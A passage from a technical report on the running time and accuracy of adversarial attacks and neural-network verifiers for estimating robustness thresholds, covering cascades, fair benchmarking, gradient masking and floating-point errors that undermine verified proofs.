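The time per evaluation depends on the network and on how many inputs are processed at once. Suppose a GPU takes 2 milliseconds for one small image and 10 milliseconds for a batch of 1,000. The 3,200 evaluations take 6.4 seconds for a single image and 32 seconds for the batch, or 0.03 seconds per image. Once the GPU is fully occupied, larger batches no longer reduce the time per image.

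Attacks on large networks can still take hours. Wünsch (2026), in *Transfer Learning of Robustness for Image Classification Neural Networks*, used PGD to train a WideResNet-34-10, a large image classifier, on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). Each image required seven attack steps and one training step per epoch, for a total of 64 million gradient evaluations. Training took 548,219 seconds, a little over six days, on an Nvidia L4 GPU. That is about 117 evaluations per second, or somewhat more if the total time includes validation. At 117 per second, a search with 3,200 evaluations would take 27 seconds per image and 7.6 hours for 1,000 images, even with batching.

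An attack's running time grows only in proportion to the time per gradient, so it doubles if the network takes twice as long to evaluate. The same is true of less conventional models. Scholten attacked TabPFN, a classifier for tables of data that takes the labelled training examples as part of its input, so each evaluation involves those examples as well as the input under attack.

### Counting the work in a verification search

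For a branch-and-bound verifier, the time for one query is roughly

set-up time + number of subproblems × time per subproblem,

up to the time limit. The time per subproblem is fairly stable for a given network and machine. The number of subproblems is one if the first relaxation proves the query, and in the worst case it doubles with every additional unstable ReLU.

The running time for an input is the sum of its query times. Eight queries with a one-hour limit each can take eight hours, but in the MNIST experiments by Bosman and colleagues, plain binary search averaged 2.8 hours of CPU time per input, or about 13 minutes per query. The 119 queries that reached the one-hour limit accounted for less than 4% of the roughly 3,240 CPU-hours, and the rest went to queries that finished or ran out of memory. When eight queries ran in parallel, time-outs accounted for about 19% of the time.

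### How much faster attacks are

Berger, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Empirical Analysis of Upper Bounds for Robustness Distributions using Adversarial Attacks*, a paper for the 19th Learning and Intelligent Optimization Conference. According to Wünsch, the method is a binary search with attacks such as PGD, which produces near-optimal upper bounds with running times two to four orders of magnitude shorter than those of complete verification.

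Bosman and van Rijn, who helped write the paper, supervised Wünsch's thesis, which is some reason to trust the second-hand summary. But Wünsch doesn't quantify "near-optimal" or specify the networks and hardware behind the speed-up. The paper's code repository, ADA-research's *Robustness-Estimation-Experiments*, contains the trained networks and scripts for reproducing the MNIST experiments with VERONA, so users can measure the speed-up on their own machines.

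If an attack were two to four orders of magnitude faster than the average of 2.8 hours per MNIST input, it would take between 1 and 100 seconds. This is only an illustration, since the speed-up may not apply to those runs, but the 6.4 seconds in the example above fall within that range. The computing times for UG100, Marro and Lombardi's dataset of exact distances, also fit a speed-up of this size. The whole study took about 5,700 times as long per network-image pair as the faster attacks alone, though part of that difference comes from the hardware.

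A range this wide is to be expected, because the attack's running time is nearly fixed while that of complete verification varies enormously. The attack's speed advantage can also be much smaller. On one CIFAR-10 ResNet, β-CROWN averaged only 1.6 seconds per query on a GPU, and a PGD attack with ten restarts might not be much faster.

### CIFAR-10 and GTSRB

Bosman and colleagues got less precise results on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB than on MNIST because more queries on the more complex networks ended without an answer, which left looser bounds. They conclude that complete verification takes too much computation to generate reliable robustness distributions for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

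A wide gap between the bounds also takes a long time to reach, because the search has to try every size between them before it stops. If every query from 3/255 to 9/255 times out after one hour, the search runs for seven hours without tightening either bound.

Not every network for these datasets had wide gaps. On resnet_4b, the conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network from the section on grids, the grid limited precision more than the verifier did.

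Bosman and colleagues found that adversarial training generally made verification slower for fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and significantly improved robustness. The two effects are probably connected, because a larger ε* means larger boxes for the queries on either side of it. In Wünsch's results for the WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, the median upper bound from attacks was 0.003 with conventional training and 0.028 with adversarial training. If the true values differ by a similar factor, the queries on either side of ε* use boxes about nine times as wide for the adversarially trained network.

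Robust networks are not always slow to verify. In the tests by Tjeng and colleagues, a small convolutional network was much faster to verify after certified training than after training on adversarial examples. Bosman and colleagues also mention this advantage, but they studied only what they class as adversarial training, because it takes less computation than certified training.

Time-outs were far less common in other work on the same datasets. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses α,β-CROWN to check whether circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce some of its behaviour, still do so when the input changes slightly. With a 45-second limit, 1% of the checks timed out on CIFAR-10 and 1.6% on GTSRB. These results don't contradict those of Bosman and colleagues, because the networks and the property were different, and each check used a perturbation size chosen in advance,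 whereas a search for ε* keeps moving towards the sizes that are hardest to resolve.

### How the cost of a query depends on its size

The toy network with two ReLUs from the section on complete verification shows the basic pattern. Its ε* is 0.5. The table assumes a verifier that first tries a quick attack, then tries a linear bound, and finally splits on the first ReLU.

| Query size | What settles the query |
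|---|---|
| up to about 0.31 | one linear bound, no split |
| from about 0.31 to 0.5 | one split, with a linear bound for each half |
| above 0.5 | one step of FGSM, which finds an adversarial example |

When the perturbation radius is far below ε*, the margin stays well above zero and a loose bound is enough to prove robustness. When it is far above ε*, adversarial examples are plentiful and an attack usually finds one before the verifier has to branch. Close to ε*, the smallest margin is close to zero, so the verifier must either prove robustness with very tight bounds or find a very small adversarial region.

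Verification can take longer just below ε* than just above it. Below ε*, the verifier has to prove every subproblem, and a single difficult one can use up the whole time limit. A query just above ε* can stop at the first adversarial example, which is quick if the verifier explores the right subproblem early but can otherwise take as long as a proof.

The time-outs and memory errors in the MNIST experiments fit this pattern because they clustered around the threshold. Several studies that varied the perturbation size show the rising part of the curve. Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on attacks that may change a few pixels by any amount, so ε in these tests is the number of pixels.

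| Pixels that may change | Share of candidate instances verified |
|---|---|
| 3 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 86.6% |

The true effect of ε is probably larger than it appears in the table, because Deng and colleagues tested two of the hardest networks only at ε = 3. Difficulty increases with ε partly because there are more possible sets of pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which allow about 80 million choices of three pixels and 2.4 trillion choices of five.

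*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) studies a broader property that covers all inputs the network classifies with at least a given confidence. On the HAR benchmark, the verifier proved the property at ε = 0.001 for every confidence threshold of 0.6 or more. At ε = 0.01, it ran out of time or memory for thresholds of 0.8 and below. Lowering the threshold at a fixed ε also made proofs slower. On a network for aircraft collision avoidance, verifying one version of the property took 182 seconds at a threshold of 0.99 and 6,742 seconds at 0.7, and timed out at 0.6. Inputs with low confidence tend to lie near a decision boundary, so this may be the same effect.

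Larger boxes produce more unstable ReLUs and looser bounds. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) used specially constructed networks to separate the effect of loose bounds from that of the complexity of the network's linear regions. Verifiers slowed down or timed out as the bounds got looser, so loose bounds alone can increase running time.

#### Non-monotone times in a cascade of verifiers

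In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) report running times that rise and then fall as ε grows. They ran a fast linear verifier on each MNIST image. If it could not prove the image robust, they ran a slower verifier based on semidefinite programming (SDP), which uses a tighter relaxation. On a network with 500 hidden units, the fastest version of this cascade averaged 111 minutes per image at ε = 0.1 and 120 minutes at ε = 0.2, and the average fell at ε = 0.25.

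According to the paper, the fast verifier fails on more images at intermediate perturbation sizes, and those images then need the slow one. At ε = 0.25, many images are "clearly non-robust", and the cascade rejects them early.

The first half of this explanation is sound, but the second needs correcting because both verifiers are incomplete, meaning they can prove that an image is robust but not that it isn't. The SDP verifier spends about 35 minutes on each of the nine wrong classes, checking them one at a time and stopping as soon as it fails to rule one out. An image that passes therefore takes more than five hours, while one that fails on the first class takes 35 minutes. The average time falls when the verifier fails to verify more images, whether or not those images have adversarial examples.

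The times for the SDP verifier alone show the same effect more clearly. It averaged 329 minutes at ε = 0.1, 296 minutes at ε = 0.2, and 156 minutes in another example, which seems to be for ε = 0.25 because the cascade certifies the same 36% of images. A complete verifier could not save time this way, because it has to continue until it has a definite answer. So these measurements confirm that average time need not rise with ε, but they are not evidence that queries far above ε* are easy to refute.

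#### Attacks are slowest when they fail

An attack that stops at its first success often needs only a few steps at radii above ε*. Below ε*, it can't succeed, so it uses its full step budget unless it has a rule for stopping early, such as the cycle detection of Doldo and colleagues.

In the MNIST search for an input with ε* = 0.0487, three of the eight queries are above ε* and five are below. In the tests by Doldo and colleagues, PGD typically needed no more than three steps on the images it broke. If the attack succeeds that quickly at all three larger sizes, those queries take at most nine steps in total. The five failed queries take 5 × 400 = 2,000 steps, so nearly all of the work goes into queries that provide no information. For a very fragile input, with adversarial examples at every grid size, the whole search might take about 24 steps.

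The query at 0.049 is only just above ε*, so in practice the attack may well fail there too. If it does, the failed attempt takes another 400 steps, and the search moves up to larger perturbation sizes and ends with a looser bound.

These savings depend on the implementation. In Scholten's version of PGD, every restart runs for the full number of steps and the program keeps the result with the highest loss, so a successful attack takes as long as a failed one. Batching can also eliminate the savings if the program keeps successfully attacked images in the batch until the last image finishes, because fragile images then take as long as robust ones.

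The same query can therefore be hard for both an attack and a verifier but for different reasons, or hard for only one of them. Far below ε*, a verifier may need only one linear bound to prove that no adversarial example exists, which 400 steps of PGD can't establish. Far above ε*, both are quick if the verifier starts with an attack. Just above ε*, the attack is likely to miss the few adversarial examples that exist, and the verifier may run for hours.

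### What makes a comparison fair

Times from different machines are not directly comparable, so Deng and colleagues compared verification rates instead of calculating mean times. These rates still depend on the time limit, which was 30 minutes for most of their networks but five hours per instance in earlier work.

A core-hour and a GPU-hour are different amounts of computation, and no exchange rate between them holds for all programs. It is better to report the number and model of the cores and GPUs, along with wall-clock time and total processor time. A program should also run on hardware that suits it. According to the readme of ADA Research Group's *VERONA*, α,β-CROWN relies heavily on GPU parallelism for practical performance, but the package's default installation uses only the CPU. Running times measured with that installation will make α,β-CROWN look much slower than it is.

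Hardware can also distort comparisons between networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* ran its TaxiNet checks on a two-core CPU and the others on a GPU. 5% of the TaxiNet checks timed out, a higher share than on the image datasets, but the hardware may explain most of that difference.

A GPU usually works in the background while the main program carries on, so a clock in the main program may stop before the GPU has finished and make the attack look faster than it was. Wünsch avoided this by synchronising with the GPU before reading the time. He also reserved each GPU for a single job so that other users' work could not slow it down.

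Attacking 1,000 images in one batch that takes 32 seconds works out to 0.03 seconds per image, but attacking a single image still takes 6.4 seconds in the earlier example. A study should state whether it measured the average time per image in a batch or the time for a single image. If an attack processes 1,000 images at once, the fair comparison is with a verifier that also uses the whole machine, for example by running one query on each core.

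**Time-outs.** An average that includes time-outs depends on the limit. Suppose nine queries take 10 seconds each and a tenth would take 10 hours.

| Time limit | Average time per query |
|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 19 seconds |
| 1 hour | 369 seconds |
| none | 3,609 seconds |

Leaving out the unresolved query gives an average of 10 seconds, which is worse still. The median is 10 seconds in every case, which describes a typical query fairly but doesn't reflect the one query that accounts for most of the total running time. A study should therefore report the number of time-outs next to any average and specify what the time limit covers. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, the 45-second limit applies to the branch-and-bound phase, so a query could take longer in total.

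A fair comparison of running times accounts for precision. An attack that stops with an upper bound 10% above ε* gives a less precise result than a verifier that narrows ε* to within 1%, and only the verifier provides a lower bound. One fair way to compare two methods is to measure how long each takes to reach the same upper bound on the same images. Verifiers can be compared by the time they take to reduce the gap between the lower and upper bounds to a given width. A graph of the bounds against time is better, because one method may be ahead after a minute and another after an hour.

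At very high precision, verifiers can also return wrong answers. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* set ε to 0.999 times the exact threshold ε*, where the correct answer is "robust", and several verifiers reported adversarial examples. A comparison this close to ε* therefore has to check correctness as well as speed.

Some published running times appear to have been calculated rather than measured. For their basic cascade at ε = 0.1, Maleki and Adibi report 190.8 minutes per image on one network and 59.22 on another. The linear verifier left 58% and 18% of the images unproved on these networks, and the reported times are exactly those percentages of 328.98 minutes, the average for the SDP verifier alone. Such a calculation assumes that the SDP verifier takes its average time on the remaining images. That is doubtful, because they include all the images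 on which it gives up early.

The units need checking too. Maleki and Adibi state that the SDP verifier takes about 35 minutes per wrong class, but one of their tables gives almost the same numbers in seconds. The nine entries for one image add up to 315, which is close to the reported average of 329 minutes per image only if the entries are in minutes. If the table's label is right instead, the verifier was 60 times faster than the rest of the paper indicates.

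## Dividing a time budget between attacks and verification

A complete verifier used alone spends part of its time on queries that faster methods could settle. An attack can rule out most of the grid above ε*, and an incomplete verifier can often rule out much of the grid below it. The complete verifier then only has to check the sizes in between.

### A procedure for one input

1. Run several different attacks, measure the distance of every adversarial example and move the closest ones towards x₀. The smallest distance is the upper bound.
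2. Run a binary search below that bound with an incomplete verifier. The largest size it proves robust is the lower bound.
3. Send the complete verifier a grid value strictly between the bounds, and update the bounds as in an ordinary binary search.
4. Repeat step 3 until the gap is small enough, no untried value remains or the time runs out.

On the 200-value MNIST grid, the plain binary search for an input with ε* = 0.0487 took eight queries. Suppose an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.053 and an incomplete verifier proves robustness up to 0.041. Five grid values lie strictly between these bounds: 0.043, 0.045, 0.047, 0.049 and 0.051. They divide the interval into six parts, so binary search needs at most three exact queries. For this input two can be enough, because the query at 0.047 returns a proof and the query at 0.049 returns an adversarial example.

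| Bounds before the first exact query | Untried grid values | Exact queries at most |
|---|---|---|
| none | 200 | 8 |
| upper bound 0.053 | 26 | 5 |
| upper bound 0.053, lower bound 0.023 | 14 | 4 |
| upper bound 0.053, lower bound 0.041 | 5 | 3 |

The combined procedure usually saves a smaller share of the time than of the queries, because it mostly removes easy queries. Suppose the queries at 0.047 and 0.049 take 30 minutes each and the other six take one minute each. The plain search then takes 66 minutes, and the combined procedure still takes 60, plus the time for the attack and the incomplete verifier. The procedure saves far more time when the bounds from the attack and the incomplete verifier are already close enough that no exact query is needed. For example, someone who only needs to know that the input is robust at 0.03 can stop after step 2.

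Even so, it makes sense to be generous with the cheap steps. If an extra minute of attacks has a 5% chance of making a one-hour query unnecessary, it saves three minutes on average. Maleki and Adibi give the general formula for a cascade of methods, in which each method handles only the inputs that the previous ones left open. With three methods, the average time per input is

T₁ + u₁T₂ + u₂T₃,

where T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the methods' average times and u₁ and u₂ are the shares of inputs still open after the first and second methods. In their example, each method takes twice as long as the one before, and each of the first two settles 40% of the inputs. The cascade then takes 25% less time than the slowest method alone. By the same formula, a first step pays for itself if the share it settles is larger than T₁/T₂. A six-second attack before a one-hour query only has to settle one query in 600.

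A slower verifier can fail to prove something that a faster one can. In one of Maleki and Adibi's tests, the semidefinite verifier certified 22% of the images on its own and 36% in combination with the fast linear verifier. They attribute this to the semidefinite solver often failing to converge. A proof from any verifier is enough, so the lower bound for an input should be the largest one that any of them has proved.

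### Where to put the first exact query

With bounds of 0.041 and 0.053, the first exact query could be at the midpoint, 0.047, or just below the attack's bound, at 0.051. If ε* is between 0.051 and 0.053, a proof at 0.051 ends the search after one query. Bisection would also need that proof, but only after a query at 0.047. If ε* is lower, the verifier finds an adversarial example at 0.051, and the search could take up to three more queries.

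The better choice depends on how much one trusts the attack. Let p be the probability that ε* lies in the top grid step, and suppose that the other five steps are equally likely. If every query gets an answer, the average number of queries is

- 3.4 − 2.4p when the search starts at 0.051 and then bisects the rest
- 2.8 − 0.8p when it bisects from the beginning.

Bisection and starting at the top need the same number of queries on average when p, the probability that the answer lies in the top step, is 0.375. If all six steps are equally likely, bisection needs 2.7 queries on average and starting at the top needs 3.0. If p is 0.8, bisection needs 2.2 and starting at the top needs 1.5.

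A strong pool of attacks can plausibly exceed the break-even value. In UG100, the pool's bound was within 1/255 of the exact minimum for about 80% of the MNIST images. But 1/255 is almost two steps of this grid, so the share within one step is at most that. A single attack with default settings is less likely to justify starting at the top.

These averages leave out running time. If the attack's bound is tight, 0.051 is just below ε*, where queries tend to be slowest. If the query times out after an hour, the bounds are still 0.041 and 0.053. A successful proof at 0.047 in that hour would have halved the gap.

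If there is enough time to finish the search and the attacks have been reliable on similar inputs, the first query should be just below the attack bound. This query is slow, but the search will probably need that proof eventually. If the budget may run out, it is safer to start in the middle. With two processors, a search can run both queries at once and cancel the one at 0.047 if the verifier proves robustness at 0.051 first.

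### How much time attack-first designs save

In the experiments by Carlini and colleagues, the binary search with Reluplex started from the distance found by the attack. For the ordinary network, this distance averaged 0.063 under the l∞ norm. Narrowing an interval of that width to 0.001 takes about six queries, compared with nine for an interval of width 0.5. Under the l₁ norm, the mean distance was 7.55, so the search needs about 13 queries. Reluplex finished six of the 90 l₁ cases, compared with 38 for l∞. The longer search partly explains this difference, but each l₁ query is also harder because the l₁ version adds a ReLU for every pixel.

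When an attack's distance is used to limit the search of a direct minimiser, the limit needs to be somewhat larger than that distance. Otherwise, small numerical differences between the attack and the solver can exclude the example that the attack found. Marro and Lombardi therefore multiplied the distance by 1.05 and gave MIPVerify two minutes to find any adversarial example within that limit. If it failed, they tried factors of 1.25, 1.5 and 2. They started a longer run only if the short one had found an adversarial example but had not proved it was the closest.

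Attacks can also continue during verification. The verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) runs a 40-step PGD attack before branch and bound. During the search, it repeats attacks with randomly chosen settings and tests the inputs that minimize its linear bounds.

*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) measured a large speed-up from attacking first. The program runs FGSM and its iterative version, and computes bounds only if both fail. On 512 MNIST images at ε = 0.1, the mean time fell from 1.21 seconds to 0.22, with 0.08 seconds spent on attacks and 0.14 on bounds. The attacks found adversarial examples for about 40% of the images.

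This result doesn't show how much time an attack would save a complete verifier. The baseline was α-CROWN, an incomplete verifier, so its time on the vulnerable 40% was bound to be wasted. Many complete verifiers already run an attack before they start splitting, so adding another would save less time.

Skipping 40% of the images also explains only part of the speed-up. If all images took equally long, the mean would fall to 0.6 × 1.21 + 0.08 = 0.81 seconds. For the mean to fall to 0.22 seconds, the refuted images would have to take about 2.7 seconds each without the attack, and the others only 0.23 seconds. This could happen if α-CROWN keeps adjusting its slopes for longer when a proof fails, but a difference between the two set-ups could also explain the lower mean.

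Another of the paper's tables is also reason for caution, because the share of images proved robust for one MNIST network rises from 18% at ε = 0.01 to 78% at ε = 0.08. Every proof at 0.08 also covers 0.01, so the share at 0.01 should be at least as high, apart from small differences between random samples.

### Attacks guided by branch and bound

When ordinary attacks fail and the verifier can't find a proof either, one option is an attack that uses the verifier's own bounds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, introduced BaB-Attack, which searches the on/off patterns of the ReLUs instead of following gradients through the space of pixel values. It combines three methods:

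- **Beam search.** BaB-Attack splits several ReLUs at once and computes a lower bound on the margin for each resulting subproblem. It discards those with a positive bound and continues with a random selection of the others that favours the lowest bounds. This takes it deep into the tree quickly, whereas a verifier usually builds a wide, shallow tree.
- **Diving.** Cheap attacks supply a pool of near misses, which are inputs that almost change class. If, say, 90% of them have a certain ReLU on, BaB-Attack fixes it to "on". A mixed-integer solver then has far fewer cases to consider.
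- **Local search.** Starting from one near miss, BaB-Attack keeps most ReLUs as they are and lets the solver change only those on which the near misses disagree.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on images that α,β-CROWN could not prove robust and that had survived AutoAttack and two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. Six adversarially trained networks had 3,200 such images in total, about 5% of the test images, while two networks with certified training had only one between them.

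BaB-Attack broke 88 of the 3,200 images. A mixed-integer solver with the same one-hour limit broke 56, and the best of six other attacks, a long run of Square Attack, broke seven. On five of the six networks, BaB-Attack's successful attacks averaged one to three minutes and were 9 to 18 times as fast as the solver's.

These results are impressive for images that had survived so many attacks, but at least 95% of the hard images remained undecided. BaB-Attack is therefore a poor use of time on most inputs, and Zhang and colleagues recommend filtering the inputs with simpler attacks first. In the procedure above, it fits best just below the best attack bound, before or alongside the first exact query. Zhang reports in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* that it is now part of α,β-CROWN.

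The near misses from failed attacks are worth keeping, even though they are not adversarial examples. On the larger MNIST network, beam search alone found adversarial examples for six images, and adding local search around the near misses raised this to 31.

#### Complete verifiers that look for adversarial examples first

Two verifiers from 2025 apply a similar idea without giving up completeness. ABONN, by Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, gives every open subproblem the score

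λ · (number of splits so far / number of ReLUs) + (1 − λ) · (its margin bound / the lowest margin bound),

with λ = 0.5. A high score suggests that the subproblem may contain an adversarial example. ABONN favours high scores but sometimes visits neglected branches in case the scores are misleading. In a network with thousands of ReLUs, the first term is tiny after a few dozen splits, so the margin bound largely determines the order. Oliva, from *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, uses the same kind of score and either always follows the highest one or begins with some random choices.

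Of 512 queries about three CIFAR-10 networks, the greedy version of Oliva resolved 377, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. The same verifier with a first-come, first-served order resolved 115, and α,β-CROWN resolved 176. The comparison is unfair to α,β-CROWN, which is designed for GPUs, because the tests ran on an eight-core CPU machine. On MNIST there was little or no gain. ABONN resolved 149 queries, against 154 for its first-come, first-served baseline.

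The gains came mainly from queries that have an adversarial example. To prove robustness, a verifier has to settle every subproblem, so the order it handles them in should matter much less. Oliva's median speed-up was 2.2× and its largest was 81×, but on one MNIST query it took about 50 times as long as the baseline. The Oliva paper's claim that reordering does not reduce performance is therefore too strong.

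In a search for ε*, this makes the new ordering most useful on queries that are probably just above the threshold. Below the threshold, a better choice of which ReLU to split may help more. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* splits the neurons that contributed most to the false adversarial examples that a loose relaxation produces.

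### Correcting attack bounds with a verified sample

Finding ε* exactly for each of 1,000 inputs often takes too long. The MNIST experiments by Bosman and colleagues averaged 2.8 CPU-hours per input, and at that rate 1,000 inputs would take 2,800 CPU-hours. A faster plan is to attack all 1,000 inputs, find ε* exactly for a random sample, and use the sample to estimate how far the attack bounds for the other inputs are from their exact ε*.

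The simplest way to correct an attack's distance d is to fit a straight line to the verified sample. If the fit is ε* ≈ 0.96d, an unverified input with d = 0.053 gets an estimate of about 0.051. Marro and Lombardi found that such a line fits well on small networks.

A line through the middle of the data is too high for some inputs and too low for others. Quantile regression instead fits a line that a chosen share of the true values should fall below. If the 1% line is 0.8d, the estimate for the input with d = 0.053 is 0.042. Only about 1% of similar inputs should have an ε* below their estimate.

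Marro and Lombardi tested such lines on images not used for the fit, with 18 networks and two groups of attack settings. In 35 of the 36 combinations, between 0.9% and 1.3% of the true values fell below the 1% line, and in the other, 4.1% did. The 99% line was less reliable, and in the worst case only 90% of the values fell below it. This is probably because many attack distances are almost exact, so the 99% line runs very close to many points and a tiny shift moves many of them across it. The lower reliability matters little in practice, because the attack distance is already a valid upper bound.

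The 1% line needs a large sample, since only one value in a hundred should fall below it. A simple alternative for smaller samples uses the smallest ratio ε*/d among n verified inputs and assumes no particular distribution. If the verified inputs and a new input are a random sample from the same source, the new input's ratio is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 ratios, so it falls below that minimum with probability at most 1/(n + 1). With 99 verified inputs, this probability is at most 1%, and the exact searches take about 277 CPU-hours instead of 2,800.

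Inputs that the verifier can't finish should stay in the sample, with their proved lower bound in place of ε*. This can only lower the smallest ratio, so the 1/(n + 1) rule still holds. Leaving them out would probably make the attack look better than it is. Marro and Lombardi fitted their lines without the unsolved images, so their error rates apply only to images that MIPVerify could solve.

#### Why the result is an estimate

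The error rate of a corrected value applies to a group of inputs. A 1% rate means that about ten in 1,000 inputs have an ε* below their estimate, but it doesn't identify them, so the corrected value is not a guaranteed lower bound for any one input. It is not an upper bound either. In the example, the incomplete verifier's 0.041 is close to the quantile estimate of 0.042, but only 0.041 is proven for that input.

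The correction also depends on the conditions under which the sample was verified. Marro and Lombardi caution that their results may not hold for other data or other defended models. The average excess in their experiments ranged from 0.3% to 8.8% across networks, so a line fitted to one network can be badly wrong for another. A different attack, or the same attack with fewer steps, also needs a new fit. The correction is least reliable for a defence that hides useful gradients, because the attack can then fail by a large and irregular amount.

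When an adversary chooses the inputs, the assumption of random sampling no longer holds. The adversary can look for the rare inputs on which the attack does worst, and the error on those can be much higher than the average.

### Matching the evidence to the purpose

When comparing two networks, the exact queries should go to the one that looks more robust rather than to both. Suppose the mean attack bounds on the same inputs are 0.065 for network A and 0.050 for network B. B's true mean can't be above 0.050, even if the attack was poor, so the ranking can be wrong only if A's bounds are much too high. If a verified sample indicates that A's mean bound is at most 10% above its true mean, then A's true mean is at least about 0.059, which is still higher than B's.

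Screening means deciding which inputs are too close to a decision boundary to trust. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack method attacks each incoming input and flags it if the attack succeeds within ε. A person or a slower, more robust model can then handle the flagged inputs. With an exact attack, this protects against perturbations up to ε. If a perturbation of at most ε turns x into x′ and changes its class, then x is within ε of x′ and has a different class, so the attack on x′ must succeed.

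A heuristic attack can miss x, so the guarantee no longer holds. If we then run an incomplete verifier on the inputs that the attack did not flag, it proves some of them robust, and only the rest need a complete verifier.

| Purpose | Evidence needed | Work for the complete verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking two networks | Attack bounds for both on the same inputs, and a check on how loose they are for the network that looks more robust | A random sample from that network |
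| Estimating ε* for many inputs | Attack bounds with a correction fitted to the same network and attack | A random sample |
| Screening for fragile inputs | An adversarial example within the chosen ε | None |
| Clearing inputs as safe at a chosen ε | A proof for each input | Inputs that neither the attack nor the incomplete verifier settles |
| Certifying one input at a required ε | A proof at that ε | At most one query, if it gets an answer |
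| Locating ε* for one input | A proof and an adversarial example one grid step apart | Grid values between the cheap bounds |

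## Checking a bound before relying on it

An adversarial example gives a correct upper bound only if the saved input is valid, is as close to x₀ as reported and changes the class on the deployed network. Even then, a weak attack can leave the bound far above the true minimum. The correctness of a lower bound depends on the verifier's code, its arithmetic and the file it read.

### Re-evaluating the saved input

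An attack should save the adversarial input as well as its distance. A separate script can then check that every value is in the valid range, measure the distance from x₀ and run the deployed model on the input. This script should share as little code as possible with the attack.

The distance has to be in the same units as ε. Many image networks normalise their input by subtracting a mean from each pixel value and dividing by a standard deviation. If the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25, a perturbation of 0.03 becomes 0.12, so measuring the distance after normalisation makes ε* look four times as large as it is. Clipping the normalised values to the range from 0 to 1 is also wrong, because it confines every pixel to original values between 0.5 and 0.75. An error of a factor of 255 usually means one program uses pixel values from 0 to 255 and the other uses values from 0 to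 1.

The network's output also needs recomputing. In the 2026 verification competition, some tools omitted the outputs for their adversarial examples or reported outputs that differed from those of the reference software. Ladner and colleagues therefore ignored all reported outputs and ran each input through the network again.

### Gradient masking

A network masks its gradients if they are zero or misleading even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Suppose the toy network first rounds its input to the nearest multiple of 0.02, much as in Goodfellow's test of the CLEVER score. The rounding raises ε* only from 0.3 to 0.31, but it makes the slope zero almost everywhere. PGD therefore never moves from its starting point, so it fails at every ε when it starts from x = 0. With a random start at ε = 0.4, it succeeds only if the starting point is already misclassified, and its probability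 of success drops from 37.5% to about 11%.

The remedy is to leave out the rounding when computing the gradient but keep it when computing the prediction. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this idea in a 2018 study of nine published defences. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and their attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

The tests below can reveal masking and the more ordinary faults of an attack.

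| Test | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the gradient at x₀ | Nearly all slopes are zero | Rounding in the network, or a loss that has levelled off |
| Compare FGSM with PGD at the same ε | FGSM breaks more images | Misleading gradients or a poor step size |
| Run a gradient-free attack | It breaks many images that PGD missed | Masked gradients |
| Try random points in the box | Some are adversarial where PGD failed | Masked gradients or a programming error |
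| Double the steps, then the restarts | The bound keeps falling | Too few steps or restarts |
| Replace cross-entropy with the CW or DLR loss | The bound drops sharply | An unsuitable loss |
| Increase ε | Fewer images break | Settings that suit only some sizes |
| Set ε to 0.5 | Some images survive | A failed attack |

A gradient-free attack has less information than PGD, so it should rarely do better. In the last test, every box is large enough to contain the uniform grey image, so an image can survive only if the network puts it in the same class as that grey image.

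The same reasoning applies to the results of Siedel and colleagues, whose attacks found no adversarial example for about 4% of the images on an adversarially trained network. Their main attack could take 10,000 steps of l₂ length 0.005, for a total distance of 50, and every CIFAR-10 image is within an l₂ distance of 27.7 from uniform grey. Most of these failures therefore probably happened because the attack got stuck rather than because the image was robust.

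Passing the tests doesn't prove that a bound is tight. On the rounded toy network, PGD gives the same result after 10 steps as after 10,000, so a result that stops changing with more steps is reassuring only if the attack has moved from its starting point. An attack can also get stuck in a local minimum even when the network's gradients are sound.

### Rounding errors and solver tolerances

As König and colleagues note, the verification literature usually treats networks as functions of real numbers. Actual networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about 7 significant digits in single precision or 16 in double precision and rounds after each operation. The result depends on the order of the operations, which differs between libraries.

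Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these differences to refute proofs by MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They worked with two small convolutional networks, at ε = 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10, and proceeded in three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove it robust. Darkening it by a further factor of less than 10⁻⁷ makes the proof fail.
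2. Use MIPVerify to find a point in the box where the margin is almost as low as possible.
3. Add random noise of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of that point, and keep each change that lowers the margin on the actual network.

They tried this on 32 images per dataset, with five ways of computing the network's convolutions. The table shows how many of the 32 proofs they refuted in each case.

| Method for convolutions | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
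|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, library default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The total is 82 of 320 cases. In 18 of them, the network already misclassified the point from step 2 before any noise was added. The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, which probably explains why it was the easiest to exploit.

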